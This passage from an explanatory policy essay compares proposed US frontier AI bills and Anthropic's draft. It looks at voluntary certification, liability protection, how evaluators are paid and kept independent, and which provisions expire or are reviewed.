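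Ball suggests making oversight voluntary. Private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers, and certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A company could leave when the certificate was no longer worth the trouble. But the legal protection would be valuable even if certification became a formality, so companies would defend the scheme to keep it. Ball expects that a different regime, perhaps much lighter, may suit the period after advanced AI has arrived, and says nobody can predict which. Amodei opposes this kind of bargain, writing that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage with strong agreement in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

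The last safeguard is to keep companies from controlling their evaluators' income. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator paid this way could still lose a client by being strict, and could lose every client if Congress repealed the law. A levy on developers, paid to an agency that chose the evaluators, would remove the risk of losing a client for being strict. But the evaluators' income would still depend on the law unless the agency could also give them other work.

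| Proposal | Who would test models | Provision for review or ending |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Outside auditors | Freeze on state laws ends after three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Licensed verifiers that developers hire | Thresholds reviewed every two years, and can only rise |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | No end date announced |
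| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | No end date reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators that developers may pay | No end date reported |

The SAFE AI Act would give private companies the least financial interest in keeping its rules, because government employees would do the testing. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office describes it as "built to adapt as the technology changes". But most of its measures, apart from the emergency power to halt a dangerous model, would take effect only after 18 months. Frontier developers should have hired private auditors well before then to meet the White House's December deadline, and those auditors would lose business if the government took over the work.
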